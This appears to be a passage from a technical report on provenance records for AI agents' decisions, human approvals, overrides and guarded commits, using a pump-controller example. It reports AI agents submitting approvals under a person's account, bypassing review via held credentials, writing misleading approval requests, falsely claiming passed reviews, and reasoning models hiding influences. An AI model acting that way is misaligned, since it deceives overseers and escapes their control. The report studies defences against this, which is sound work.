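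PROV can represent an automated approval with a program as the decider and the rule it applied as its plan. The person who wrote or approved the rule should be recorded in the rule's history. If the pump company listed that person as the approver of every change the rule let through, its records would show reviews that never took place. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) argues for recording an AI model's decisions in similar detail, with links from the model's run and input to the decision rule, the resulting action and the consequences.

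Recording the exact rule behind each automated decision makes it possible to find a bad rule. Bindschaedler and colleagues rebuilt approval records from public data and worked out what would have happened if certain rules had replaced human review. In 33,056 pull requests by coding agents, they let documentation changes skip review and reused earlier decisions on identical changes. Together these rules would have avoided 8.5% of the reviews, and about 1% of the avoided reviews had ended differently from what the rules would have decided. In 236,532 machine translations, a rule let short, low-risk passages through if they passed automatic checks. The outcome differed from the recorded human decision in roughly 63% of the cases that this rule added. Because each entry included its source, the researchers could trace the added disagreement to that rule. They tested the method on past data, not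 in a working approval system, and a disagreement does not prove that the human was right.

The design also requires each rule to specify which changes it covers, what the automatic checks test, which failures they would miss and how to undo the result. When a system reuses an earlier approval, it writes a new entry that points to the original decision. In PROV, the new approval would derive from the old one. This link prevents one review by Ben from looking like several.

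Consent by timeout is easy to mistake for a human decision. Suppose the company's policy lets a change proceed if the reviewer raises no objection within 48 hours, and Ben, the reviewer, does not reply. He may have agreed, been on holiday or never seen the message. A program applied a default at the deadline, so the record should name that program as the decider and the timeout policy as its authority. The record can include the notice sent to Ben as an entity that the program used, but it should not associate Ben with the decision, because in PROV that would give him responsibility for it. Similarly, in CHAP, each question that an AI agent asks during a task has a deadline and a default if nobody answers.

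### Decisions that an AI agent submits

Suppose Ben writes "looks fine, go ahead" in a chat, and the coding agent then submits an approval through the code-hosting site. An audit of one company's approval records found real cases in which an AI agent submitted approvals under a person's account. The record should keep the message and the submission apart:

```
wasAttributedTo(message, Ben)
used(submitting, message)
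wasGeneratedBy(approval, submitting)
wasDerivedFrom(approval, message)
wasAssociatedWith(submitting, coder, -, [prov:role="submitter"])
```

These lines would replace the ones in which Ben's review generated the approval. An investigator can now compare his message with the form that the coding agent filled in. The message did not mention a revision, so the coding agent must have chosen r2 for the ex:approves field. If Ana had saved another edit between his message and the submission, Ben might have meant the earlier revision. The record can add that the coding agent acted on Ben's behalf, but only for the submission, since it wrote r1 on Ana's behalf. If the site logs only the account name, the record can show only that Ben approved r2.

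### Emergencies and later overrides

In an emergency, the installation may come before the review. Suppose Ana installs r2 on Sunday night because the pump cannot keep up, and Ben reviews it on Monday. His review uses the installed copy and generates an approval dated Monday:

```
used(lateReview, installed)
wasGeneratedBy(lateApproval, lateReview, 2026-03-09T09:00:00)
wasAttributedTo(lateApproval, Ben)
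```

The record should not state that the installation used this approval, because the approval did not exist yet. Ana's authority was the company's emergency procedure, which the record can name as her plan for the installation. A validity check might not catch the false line `used(deploying, lateApproval)`. PROV requires an approval to exist before an activity uses it, but it allows an activity to produce its output first and use another entity later. The validity check also ignores clock times when it checks the order of events, so the company needs its own check that each approval came before the installation started.

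An override can also come after execution. Suppose a plant operator sees the pressure climbing and restores r0 on the controller. The restoration is a new activity with its own PROV agent and reason, and it generates a new installed copy derived from r0. Here "invalidated" is the correct word for the old installed copy, since it is no longer on the controller. Revision r2 is still in Git, and Ben's approval stays in force unless he withdraws it, so the deployment program might install r2 again the next night. The original installation stays in the record. CHAP's rollback command likewise adds a corrective entry and leaves the earlier ones in place.

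### Finding installations without a person's approval

A company can search records in this form for installations that had no human approval. The query below does this for records stored in PROV-O. It is written in SPARQL, W3C's query language for linked data, in which words that begin with a question mark stand for things to find.

```
SELECT ?installation ?software WHERE {
  ?installation a ex:Installation ;
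                prov:used ?software .
  ?software a ex:Software .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS {
    ?installation prov:used ?approval .
    ?approval ex:decision "approve" ;
              ex:approves ?software ;
              prov:wasAttributedTo ?person .
    ?person a prov:Person .
  }
}
```

The first half finds every installation and the revision it used. The second half removes each installation that used a person's approval of that same revision. For the pump record, the resulting list is empty. If the deployment program had installed r1 with Ben's approval of r2, the list would include that installation because the revisions do not match.

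The query also lists installations that relied on a standing rule, a timeout, a conditional approval or an approval that an AI agent submitted, and someone has to review each one. It lists emergency changes too, even if a person approved them later. Deleting the line `?installation prov:used ?approval` would remove the emergency changes that a person later approved, leaving only installations with no record of a person's approval at any time. Neither version checks whether Ben had withdrawn his approval before the installation, which requires another comparison of times.

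An installation on the list may still have been properly approved. The approval could be in the code-hosting site's bundle while the company searched only the deployment program's. The two systems could use different names for r2, such as a commit hash and a build number. Ben could have approved by telephone, or the record could have stored his agent type as plain text, so that the query did not recognise him as a Person. Under PROV's rules, missing information is unknown, so the lack of a recorded approval does not show that none was given.

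*Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (Taufer, Ng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in a university course where software logged students' requests to an AI assistant. For 37 of 140 combinations of student and assignment, the log contained no requests. The student might have been working well alone or stuck without asking for help. The researchers distinguished these cases using a separate source, the students' notebooks, which showed what code they had run and whether it had failed. The pump company could likewise check the code-hosting site's history, search its email and ask Ben.

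The query can also miss installations, because it searches only recorded ones. Comparing the record with the software on each controller would reveal some of the others. *OOM-RL II* (2026) proposes separate fields for a trading system's suggested orders, the overrides and the orders actually placed, but warns that a compatible format does not by itself establish that an archive is complete. A missing approval is stronger evidence that nobody gave it if the company can show that every review had to go through one system and that this system's archive has no gaps for the period.

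## How can an approval be tied to what was actually carried out?

To tie an approval to an execution, a company needs an approval specific enough to compare with the pending action and a program that makes the comparison before it acts. A log line that reads "Ben approved" is not specific enough because it omits the revision he approved, the evidence he had, the policy he applied and the action he meant to allow. The approval entity in the pump record includes those details, but the deployment program could still install r1 without checking them.

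Before AI agents, the login often helped tie an approval to the action that followed. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that the person who approved a merge on GitHub typically held the session that authorised it. A coding agent's own process may hold the merge credential while a person reviews the change elsewhere, so the agent can merge without approval. Holding a credential shows only that a program can act. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes this ability from authority over a particular case. In its example, a junior underwriter has access to the system but no authority to release a particular payout.

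### Checks that run before the action

A record can control an action only if a program must read it first and stops when the record is missing or doesn't match the action. An ordinary log can't do this because it is written after the event.

Branch protection on GitHub is a common check of this kind. GitHub stores the diff, the set of changed lines, at the moment of approval. If the company has turned on the option to dismiss outdated approvals, a later change to the diff cancels the approval, and nobody can merge until someone approves again. If the company requires one approval and has no rule about later changes, Ana could push a limit of 7.9 bar after Ben approved 7.5 bar, and his approval would still count.

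Google makes a similar check when software starts running. *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes how a job on the company's internal computing clusters gets the cryptographic certificate it needs to reach other services. The central controller first checks the job against a policy for that service. By default, the code and its configuration must come from the reviewed repository, and a signed build record must link the program to its source. This check applies even if the employee who requests the deployment has permission to deploy. In an emergency, a developer can override the check by giving a justification. The system then logs the override with a reference to a snapshot of the deployed code and notifies the security team. The default policy relies on the repository's review process, since submitting code there "generally implies" that somebody reviewed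 it.

### Guarded commits, step by step

Bindschaedler and colleagues propose a check against one specific human decision. Their design covers actions that a workflow cannot cleanly undo, such as merging code or publishing a translation. For the merge of r2, it would work like this:

1. A transaction manager, which is separate from the coding agent, opens a transaction for the merge. It fixes the version of the approval policy and the portion of the ledger that counts for this transaction. The ledger is an append-only list of decisions, so programs can add entries but cannot alter old ones.
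2. A validator examines the plan of the workflow, a diagram of its possible routes, and confirms that every route to the merge passes through a suitable review gate.
3. The workflow assembles the evidence that the policy demands, such as the diff and the test results, into a snapshot identified by its hash. The review screen shows Ben this stored material, and the record includes the version of the software that displayed it.
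4. Ben approves, edits or rejects. The system appends his decision to the ledger with the snapshot, his identity and credentials, the policy version and the time.
5. A small program called the commit adapter compares the ledger entry with the pending merge. Only the adapter holds the credential for merging, and it uses that credential only if the entry meets four conditions.

| What the adapter checks | A pump case that would fail |
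|---|---|
| The workflow took a route in the validated plan and passed a gate that is valid for that route | Ben reviewed at the gate for documentation changes, but the workflow took the route for control software |
| The decision used the policy version and ledger state fixed at the start | The transaction began under version 3 of the review policy, and the decision cites version 2 |
| The content to be merged has the hash in the decision | Somebody changed 7.5 to 7.9 after Ben approved |
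| A reused or automated decision passes its own tests | The system reuses an old approval from an engineer who no longer has authority over pumps |

The controlled runtime, or signed records of each step, show which route the workflow took. The coding agent never reports this itself, because an agent that skipped the review could claim to have passed it.

If any check fails, the adapter does nothing, and the case goes back for validation or a new decision. Even with a valid approval, the merge can fail if GitHub is unavailable. The adapter then retries with an identifier derived from the approval record, so a server that supports such identifiers can detect the repeated request and avoid acting twice.

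All of this depends on keeping the credential away from the coding agent. The researchers suggest short-lived tokens that only the adapter receives, a network block that keeps the agent from reaching the merge service directly, or a sandbox without access to the credential. They note that coding tools on a developer's machine typically run commands with access to the developer's own credentials, so an agent there can bypass the adapter. The design also assumes that the transaction manager, validator, ledger service and adapter can be trusted.

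### An edit as three hashes

For Ana's edit, the three hashes in the ledger entry would be:

```
before:  hash of r1             (limit 8.0 bar)
change:  hash of Ana's edit     (replace 8.0 with 7.5)
after:   hash of r2             (limit 7.5 bar)
```

The system confirms that the three are consistent before it adds the entry to the ledger. The adapter merges only content that matches the "after" hash. The "before" hash preserves evidence of what the coding agent proposed, which a single hash of r2 would not do. If the coding agent reformatted the file after Ana's edit, the hash would change and the adapter would block the merge, even if the limit stayed the same.

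As in CHAP, an edit counts as a decision to go ahead, so Ana's edit alone could release r2 if the policy accepted her as a reviewer. The design currently allows one decision source for each gate, and rules that combine several people's approvals are left to future work.

### Reusing a past decision

Reviewers sometimes see the same case twice, for instance when a coding agent closes a pull request and opens an identical one. Bindschaedler and colleagues allow the system to reuse the earlier decision if the policy version is the same, the two cases match after normalisation, and the original reviewer's credentials still meet the requirement. Pull requests match if they have the same repository, policy version, automated check results and diff, ignoring differences such as file order and line endings. Any case that doesn't match exactly goes back to a person.

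The match can still miss a relevant difference in the code around the change, because the list does not include that code and only the automated checks can reveal the difference. Suppose another engineer has meanwhile replaced the pressure sensor's calibration file. The change from 6.0 to 7.5 would look identical, and unless a test covered the calibration, the system would apply Ben's earlier approval to a pump that behaves differently.

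Reusing an approval requires a new ledger entry because the old one refers to an earlier transaction. The new entry contains the current hashes and policy version, the result of the credential check, and a link to the original decision. The link must lead to a decision by a person or an authorised rule, not to another reuse. An investigator can also see from the entry why the system treated the later case as equivalent.

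When a developer uploads a new version of a change to Gerrit, a code review tool, Gerrit copies a reviewer's earlier vote to it if the vote meets a condition that the project has set. For the standard code review vote, the default condition is a "trivial rebase", in which the developer moves an unchanged diff and message onto a different starting point without conflicts. Projects can choose looser conditions, such as copying votes whenever the new version changes the same list of files. Under that condition, Ben's vote for 7.5 bar would carry over to a version that specifies 9.0 bar in the same file.

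Gerrit used to recompute these copied votes each time somebody opened a change. *Persist copying approvals to NoteDb*, a note accompanying a change to Gerrit's code, explains that Gerrit switched to storing each copied vote with a "copied" flag because storage was faster and a bug in the old logic had caused a security problem. A copied vote gets the time of the new version, not the time the reviewer voted, so anyone who exports these votes to a provenance record should keep the flag. Without it, Ben would appear to have reviewed a version at a time when he may not have been at work.

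### How far guarded commits have been tested

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the plan validator on 999 synthetic plans. They removed the review gate from some, put the wrong kind of gate in others, and left routes uncovered in a third group. The validator rejected every faulty plan and accepted every sound one. The test shows that the algorithm finds those three faults, which the researchers designed themselves. It did not examine whether an agent could get around the adapter.

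The public data on which they tried out rules for skipping review comprised 271,035 traces. Exact reuse alone, without those rules, gave these results:

| Source of the traces | Number | Reviews avoided by reuse alone | Decisions that differed from the recorded one, as a share of all traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests by coding agents | 33,056 | 0.9% | 0.04% |
| Machine translations of Wikipedia articles | 236,532 | 16.8% | 5.3% |
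| Suggestions from a writing assistant | 1,447 | 72.0% | 27.6% |

Reusing decisions saved almost no work on pull requests, because identical ones were rare. It saved a lot of work for the writing assistant, but about 38% of the reused decisions differed from what the writer had done. One likely reason is that the matching rule compared the preceding text and the prompt template but not the suggestion, so a writer's rejection of one sentence could be applied to a different sentence offered in the same place.

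The rebuilt record reproduced the hash of the content under review in all 252,386 cases where the trace included that content. The public data contained no proof of any reviewer's credentials, so the researchers could test the credential check only on invented credentials. They also did not compare the design with an approval system in use, such as GitHub's. The results therefore show that existing data can fill such records, but not that the records would prevent more unauthorised merges than companies' current controls do.

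### Approved work that stalls and rejected work that runs

A company can have a review gate and a complete record of the answers and still find that the answers don't control the work. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested for this in both directions. Their requirement of "refusal safety" is that no rejected effect occurs after the decision, even one that somebody later reverses. "Bounded authorization completeness" is the requirement that every approved action finishes within a set limit, provided that it is still authorised, still possible and within its conditions. At any moment, the outstanding work is:

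```
pending = actions approved in the latest decision - actions shown to be complete
```

Each requirement is easy to meet alone. An agent that never acts respects every rejection, and one that always acts completes every approval.

The researchers tested the AI models on simulated retail tasks, such as cancelling an order or changing a delivery address. They ran 100 cases on each of three models, once with an approval and once with a rejection from the same starting point, and checked the shop's data afterwards instead of relying on the model's report. None of the 300 rejected actions took place, but the models left seven of the 300 approved runs unfinished. In one, the model cancelled an order and then asked again about a second action that the user had already approved. In another, the model was arguably right to ask again, because it had found a price difference that the user might not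 have known about. In a larger set of 3,300 runs with approvals only, 68 were incomplete.

The software around the model caused more approved actions to be lost. CrewAI, a framework for building AI agents, stored approvals correctly when a task paused and resumed, but in certain workflows it did not put the approved step back in the queue. It skipped 336 of 672 approved actions and carried out none of the 672 rejected ones. After the researchers repaired the scheduling code, it carried out all 672 approved actions. These runs repeat 42 proposals under different conditions, so the result does not mean that CrewAI loses half of all approvals. Google's agent framework carried out only one of two parallel cancellations when both were approved in one reply, but carried out both when they were approved in separate replies.

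Deng and colleagues also examined public workflows for n8n, a tool that connects online services. They selected 100 whose approval steps looked interpretable, and 59 of those allowed a fair comparison between approval and rejection. Rejection stopped the protected action in 55. The other four carried out the action anyway. Three of these never tested the reviewer's answer, and one followed its rejection branch but then set the status to "Approved". All four passed a check that looked only for a review gate.

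The researchers chose cases likely to expose problems and ran them on simulated services, so their figures aren't failure rates for systems in use. They do show what a company should look for in its records. The query in the previous section finds installations without a person's approval, including any that went ahead after a rejection. Finding stalled work requires the reverse search, for approvals that no execution used. If Ben had approved a *lower* limit after a seal failure, an approval that never reached the controller could be more dangerous than an unapproved installation.

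### Approving the effect

Even if the deployment program installs exactly the revision that Ben approved, the installation may do more than he expected. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs an approved command to mark an invoice as paid. An automatic rule in the database then inserts a notification that nobody approved. The command reports success, and checking only the invoice would not reveal the notification.

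Their system, EffectMatch, asks for approval of the lasting changes and not just the command. On a database that allows it, the system runs the command provisionally, collects every change within a defined boundary, and makes the changes permanent only if they equal the approved ones. For a pump controller with a similar trial mode, the comparison might be:

```
approved:  pressure limit 6.0 -> 7.5
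observed:  pressure limit 6.0 -> 7.5
           alarm threshold 6.5 -> 8.0
result:    diverged
```

The result is "exact" if the changes carried out match the approval, "diverged" if they do not, and "indeterminate" if the system cannot establish that it detected every change. Later steps continue only if the result is exact. Each approval can be used only once, and only while the state in which it was given still holds. For example, if the company blocks a supplier after approving its invoice, the approval lapses.

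In tests on twelve business tasks, the researchers specified the permitted outcome beforehand and then introduced faults. EffectMatch saved all 36 correct runs and rejected all 117 with a wrong result. A conventional workflow, which undid its work only after an error message, accepted all 36 runs with an altered value because the change caused no error. On a broader set of 206 tasks, EffectMatch also prevented every incorrect result the researchers tried, but the reference there was a saved copy of a correct run. A real company would need someone to specify the right outcome in advance, which is harder for an open-ended coding task than for an invoice.

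Many actions have no trial mode. Once a remote bank has accepted a payment, for example, EffectMatch can only compare the result with the approval and stop the steps that depend on the payment. *AID-Guard* (2026) likewise has the user approve particular effects and their bounds. It separates evaluating a request from the power to execute it, so a request that passes evaluation receives no credential at that stage.

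Some engineering actions, such as manufacturing a circuit board, cannot be undone. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes a common set of checks for software, firmware (software stored in a device) and circuit boards. Each approval applies to one exact file or manufacturing package under one exact policy. Just before the merge, installation or submission for manufacture, the system rechecks the file or package and the policy, and checks whether the approval has been used or revoked. In the pump case, the revocation check matters if Ben withdraws his approval on Saturday, because r2 and its hash stay the same and none of the four conditions in the guarded-commit design covers a withdrawal.

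Koch also ties each piece of evidence to what it depends on. For example, a new compiler would make the old firmware tests out of date but would not affect the approval of the requirements. If nobody knows whether a dependency has changed, engineers must repeat more checks. The record stores "eligible to execute", "executed", "outcome observed" and "outcome acceptable" separately, because a permitted installation may fail halfway or finish but produce bad results. Koch has published reference code with tests of its logic, but no trial in a working engineering project.

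### What the approver sees

An approval can match the executed action and still misrepresent the approver's decision if the screen showed the approver something else. European payment rules address this for online transfers. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and the confirmation code becomes invalid if either changes. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies the same principle to AI agents. In its design, trusted software outside the agent's control writes the approval request from the action's actual parameters. The agent may add an explanation, but the screen labels it as untrusted.

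Misleading descriptions fooled a simulated approver who compared the request with the original task 54% of the time when the agent wrote the request and 3% when trusted software did. Fifteen language models acting as approvers also saw both versions, and caught 30% of the attacks with the agent's wording and 98% with the trusted wording. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials. No people took part, so the figures do not show how often Ben would notice a discrepancy. Accurate wording also did little when an agent sent request after request, and the simulated human approver still let a harmful one through in 45% to 60% of trials.

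## How are an AI agent's own steps recorded?

The pump record uses a single activity, `writing`, for everything the coding agent did between Ana's request and revision r1. This is enough to show that the agent proposed 8.0 bar. An investigator who wants to know how the agent arrived at that value needs the steps inside the activity: the files it opened, the text it sent to an AI model, the reply, and the tools it then called. PROV has no classes for these steps, but people can add their own. Researchers who run large scientific computations were already adding classes to PROV before they began using AI agents.

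### Earlier extensions of PROV

PROV can record a plan but has no vocabulary for the steps inside it. ProvONE adds that vocabulary for scientific workflows, in which programs pass data to one another. A ProvONE record can describe both the workflow's design and each run, so a reader could see that one run skipped a quality check. ProvONE came from DataONE, a network of environmental data archives. DataONE's working group last updated it in 2016, according to Newcastle University.

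PROV-ML covers the training of AI models. *Provenance Data in the Machine Learning Lifecycle in Computational Science and Engineering* (Souza, Azevedo and colleagues, 2019) introduced it by combining PROV with ML Schema, a W3C vocabulary for machine learning. The team used it in an oil and gas project that trained models on seismic images, which show underground structures. A query could trace a trained model back to the oil field its training images came from and the noise filter applied to them. If the model later performed badly at another field, engineers could check whether its training images included any from there. A follow-up paper, *Workflow Provenance in the Lifecycle of Scientific Machine Learning* (2020), reports that collecting these records added less than 1% overhead.

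Of the three, PROV-DfA covers the case most like a human override. Souza and Mattoso (2018), in *Provenance of Dynamic Adaptations in User-steered Dataflows*, designed it for people who change a computation while it is running. Their example is a simulation of turbidity currents (underwater flows of sediment) that ran for weeks. Its user adjusted it several times but lost track of the changes because nothing recorded them.

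PROV-DfA records each change as an activity called an Adaptation. A Person steers it, and a program called an Adapter carries it out. The old and new values are separate entities, and the new one is a revision of the old. One record shows a user loosening a numerical tolerance from 0.00001 to 0.001. It also shows which calculations were running then, so the user can compare the results from ten iterations before the change with the results from ten iterations after.

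PROV-DfA links a new value to its Adaptation with wasInformedBy, but PROV reserves that relation for two activities, one of which used something that the other generated. A value is an entity, so a validity check would reject the line. Anyone who exports such a record as standard PROV has to replace wasInformedBy with wasGeneratedBy.

### The classes in PROV-AGENT

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extended PROV to AI agents. Some software for building agents already logged prompts and replies, but usually kept them separate from the record of the surrounding work. Such a log might contain the prompt that led to a bad decision without showing which measurement went into the prompt or which product resulted.

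Several of the new classes follow the terms of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data. The list below gives the main classes, with examples from a metal 3D-printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

| Class | Type in PROV | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AIAgent | PROV agent | the analysis agent that chooses how to print each layer |
| AgentTool | activity | one run of the agent's decision tool |
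| AIModelInvocation | activity | one call to a language model |
| Prompt | entity | the text sent to the language model |
| AIModel | entity | the language model's name, provider and settings |
| ResponseData | entity | the language model's reply |
| Task | activity | an ordinary step, such as a physics simulation |
| DomainData | entity | sensor readings, scores and the agent's decisions |

PROV-AGENT always treats the AI agent as a PROV agent and the language model behind it as an entity. An investigator can therefore find every decision made with a particular language model, even if several AI agents used it. However, AIAgent is a subclass of PROV's general Agent class, not of SoftwareAgent. A company that searched its records for SoftwareAgents would miss any AIAgent it had not also recorded as a SoftwareAgent.

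Two other classes, SchedulingData and TelemetryData, record which machine ran a step and the load on its processors and disks. This information helps when a step fails for reasons unrelated to the AI agent, such as the machine running out of memory.

### Tracing a bad layer in a 3D print

The printer at Oak Ridge builds a metal part one layer at a time. Sensors collect data on each layer, and a physics model uses the data to predict the effects of several possible settings for the layers ahead. An analysis program scores these options. The AI agent sends the scores to a language model, GPT-4o, which picks an option. The agent also takes its earlier decisions into account, so a poor choice can affect later layers.

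For layer 2, the main lines of the record would look like this in PROV-N:

```
used(physics2, sensorData2)
wasGeneratedBy(options2, physics2)
used(scoring2, options2)
wasGeneratedBy(scores2, scoring2)

used(tool2, options2)
used(tool2, scores2)
used(tool2, decision1)
wasAssociatedWith(tool2, analysisAgent)
wasInformedBy(tool2, call2)

used(call2, prompt2)
used(call2, gpt4o)
wasGeneratedBy(response2, call2)
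wasAttributedTo(response2, analysisAgent)

wasGeneratedBy(decision2, tool2)
wasAttributedTo(decision2, analysisAgent)
```

The first group of lines describes ordinary computing, the second describes the agent's tool, and the third describes the call to the language model. The last two lines record the decision.

Suppose an inspector finds that layer 2 is full of small holes. An engineer could trace the fault as follows:

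1. Start at decision2 and follow wasGeneratedBy to tool2, the run of the tool that produced it.
2. Follow wasInformedBy to call2, and read the prompt and the reply.
3. Compare the prompt with the options and scores. The tool's code writes the prompt from these, so a missing or altered score points to a bug in that code.
4. If the prompt is correct, check whether the language model picked a sensible option. A choice that contradicts the scores points to the language model.
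5. If the choice fits the scores, continue back through the scoring program and the physics model to the sensor data. A faulty sensor could have made a bad option look good.

The link `wasInformedBy(tool2, call2)` in this chain means that the tool used something from the call, but it does not identify what it used. If the language model replied "option 3" and the tool misread this as option 2, the engineer would have to compare the two texts to notice the mismatch. Adding `wasDerivedFrom(decision2, response2)` would at least make the claimed connection explicit.

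The engineer can also search forwards for the consequences of a bad decision. The choice for each layer used the choice for the layer below it, so a search from layer 2 would return nearly all of the print's layers, which can number in the thousands. As with the painter's unused paint, use alone does not show that the earlier decision made a difference. The engineer would still need the sensor data or an inspection to find out which layers were damaged.

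### How Flowcept captures the steps

Souza and colleagues added PROV-AGENT to Flowcept, an open-source program that collects provenance from running workflows. A programmer marks each of the agent's tools with a decorator, a label above a function that makes extra code run whenever the function runs. This code saves the tool's inputs and outputs. The programmer also puts a wrapper around the language model, which passes prompts and replies through unchanged and saves a copy of each, along with the model's name, provider and settings. Flowcept gathers these records in a central database.

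The decorator records what the software sent and received, so the record does not depend on the agent's own account of its work. If a programmer adds a tool and forgets the decorator, the tool will work normally but its runs will be missing from the record. The first version also stored only an identifier and a name for each agent, although PROV-AGENT allows for tool versions and other settings. Without the versions, an engineer could not tell whether a bug in a tool's code was already there on the day of the print.

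Flowcept's current storage format is simpler than the PROV-AGENT diagram. Flowcept's *Data Schemas* describes model calls and tool runs as "task" records with different subtypes, and a shared agent_id represents the wasInformedBy link between them. The documentation also reverses the link's direction from the paper, so the tool informs the model call. If one agent handled every layer, all its calls and tool runs would share an agent_id, which alone would not show which call led to which decision. Flowcept's *Task Data Schema* includes fields for a parent task and for dependencies between tasks, and a company that needs the exact link should make sure its software fills them in.

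Engineers can query Flowcept's records while a workflow is still running, using outside assistants such as Claude Code and Codex. At Oak Ridge, an operator could investigate a strange decision at layer 2 before the printer builds many more layers on top of it.

### What the evaluation showed

Souza and colleagues demonstrated five kinds of query, including the backward and forward searches above. They ran the queries on a workflow that "mimics" the printing project because the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was unfinished. A later paper from the laboratory, *AI Agents for Enabling Autonomous Experiments* (2025), still used a simulation of the manufacturing facility.

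The demonstration shows that the model can connect a decision to its prompt and the data behind it. It did not measure how often engineers found the true cause of a fault, or whether they found it faster than with ordinary logs. The example of a hallucination (a false or unfounded output from the language model) begins after someone has identified it. The record helps explain a bad decision once someone suspects it, but the queries do not detect bad decisions by themselves.

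### Where the human approval would go

PROV-AGENT has few ways to represent human decisions. It can associate a Person or an Organization with a Campaign, the top-level activity that contains the workflows, but it has no class for an approval or an override. Flowcept's task records have a field for the user who "executed or triggered the task", but this field does not distinguish an operator who approved a particular setting from a scientist who started the print and then left.

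Suppose an operator rejects the agent's choice for layer 40 and enters a different setting. Because PROV-AGENT is built on PROV, the record can use the same pattern as Ana's edit to the pump software:

```
used(overriding40, decision40)
wasGeneratedBy(setting40, overriding40)
wasDerivedFrom(setting40, decision40, [prov:type='prov:Revision'])
wasAssociatedWith(overriding40, operator, -, [prov:role="editor"])
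used(tool41, setting40)
```

The last line is easy to forget. If the agent's tool kept reading its own list of past decisions, it would plan layer 41 as though the printer had used the rejected setting. A record with `used(tool41, decision40)` would show this mistake, as long as the software logged the tool's real input.

### Decisions by other kinds of AI model

Many AI models that guide engineering work don't use prompts. A classifier might sort weld images into good and bad, and a surrogate model might estimate the result of a simulation that would take too long to run. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* therefore criticizes PROV-AGENT as too narrow and calls for "decision provenance" whenever any model's output changes what a workflow does next.

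Suppose the pump company also had a model that estimated the probability of a seal failure, and a program that lowered the pressure whenever the estimate exceeded 0.80. The model produces 0.83, so the program lowers the pressure. To explain this, the record needs the threshold, the model's version, its exact input, any processing of the input beforehand, and the resulting action. Recording only that the program ran after the model is not enough, because with a threshold of 0.90 the same estimate would have changed nothing. If the model also produced a measure of uncertainty, the record should include that too, since an engineer might treat 0.83 very differently if the plausible range ran from 0.40 to 0.95.

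The same information matters for options that a model discards. In drug discovery, a model may screen a huge number of candidate molecules so that researchers run computationally intensive simulations on only a few. The review recommends recording which model and threshold eliminated each candidate, because they affect how to interpret the final shortlist. A researcher who later learned that the model was unreliable for one family of molecules could then find the ones it had wrongly excluded.

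A model that learns during the run is harder to record. Some workflows use new simulation results to retrain the model that chooses the next simulation, so the model that made an earlier decision may no longer exist. The review leaves open whether a record should treat the retrained model as a new version, a new state of the same model, or both. One workable approach is to record the trained states in the same way as the revisions of a file.

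### The user's side of the exchange

Taufer and colleagues, whose study of a university course showed that an empty AI log can be ambiguous, designed the Human–AI Interaction Description Language (HAIDL) to record the human side of an exchange. It has seven parts: record metadata, the user's request, the prompt, the AI's response, the user's feedback, the problem being solved, and model details. The request includes the code on the user's screen and any error message the code has just produced.

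In the pump case, a PROV-AGENT record would begin with the coding agent's work on Ana's request. A HAIDL record could add that her screen was showing a low-flow alarm when she wrote the request, which would help explain why she wanted a higher limit. HAIDL also treats her next step as part of the exchange, whether she rates the answer, edits it, asks another question or abandons it.

HAIDL also separates observations from interpretations. For example, an error message on the screen is an observation. The label "error recovery", meaning that the user asked for help because of the error, is an interpretation derived from it by a written rule. A reader who doubts the label can inspect the rule and apply a different one to the same data.

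The course produced about 800 exchanges, and the reasons for them varied with the task. In a text-processing assignment, 163 requests were for help with a concept and 106 followed an error. In an algorithms assignment, the largest group was 67 requests from students stuck on the next step. The number of requests correlated only weakly (0.12) with the number of code cells a student ran successfully, so counting prompts would have been a poor measure of students' progress. Successful runs are also a rough measure, because code can run without an error and still give a wrong answer.

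A user's feedback in HAIDL is different from an approval in the pump record. Ana might mark a response as helpful without having authority to change the pump, and a student might accept an answer by pasting it in without checking it. A company would still need a separate approval entity with the fields described earlier. The classroom trial does not show whether engineers would tolerate software that recorded their screens each time they asked for help.

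### Written reasoning and real causes

To find "the reasoning behind the decision", one of the PROV-AGENT queries retrieves the language model's reply. In PROV's terms, the reply is an entity generated by the call to the model. The record shows that the model produced this text, but not that the reasons in the text determined its decision.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and selected cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer, which indicated that it had used the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. Both models date from early 2025 and newer ones may do better or worse, but the result shows that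 a plausible explanation can omit something that changed the answer.

For the printer, the choice in the reply and the explanation for it deserve different weight. The tool reads "option 3" from the reply and acts on it, so those words helped cause the decision. The explanation might be that option 3 had the lowest predicted distortion. To test this, an engineer could swap the distortion scores of two options in the saved prompt and run the call several times. If the language model kept choosing option 3, distortion was probably not the deciding factor. The saved prompt is often more useful than the saved explanation because it makes such experiments possible.

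### Repeating a recorded call

The experiment works only if the engineer can still use the same language model. Oak Ridge's agent called GPT-4o through a cloud service, and its example code requested the model as "gpt-4o", a name OpenAI has used for several successive versions. A record that contains only this name does not identify which version the agent used. Recording the provider's dated version name would identify it, but the provider can still withdraw that version.

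Even the same version of a model can give different replies to the same prompt, because language models usually choose words with some randomness. The "temperature" setting that Flowcept stores controls the amount of randomness. A company that runs a model on its own computers can keep the model file and hold more of the settings constant, though *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* notes that calculations on the specialised chips used for AI may still not repeat exactly.

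The review suggests that engineers state what kind of repetition they need. For the printer, an exact replay would produce the same reply word for word. A looser standard would require the same choice of option at each layer, and a still looser one would require only that the parts be of the same quality on average. When none of these is possible, an engineer can still use the saved inputs to reconstruct the evidence behind each decision. That is usually enough for an investigation, which needs to establish what information the agent had and what it did.

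### Size, confidentiality and deletion

The median HAIDL record of a single exchange was 4.53 kilobytes, about the size of a page or two of plain text, although 5% of records exceeded 61.79 kilobytes. Saving records was fast, and the system's own processing added no more than 25 milliseconds to each request.

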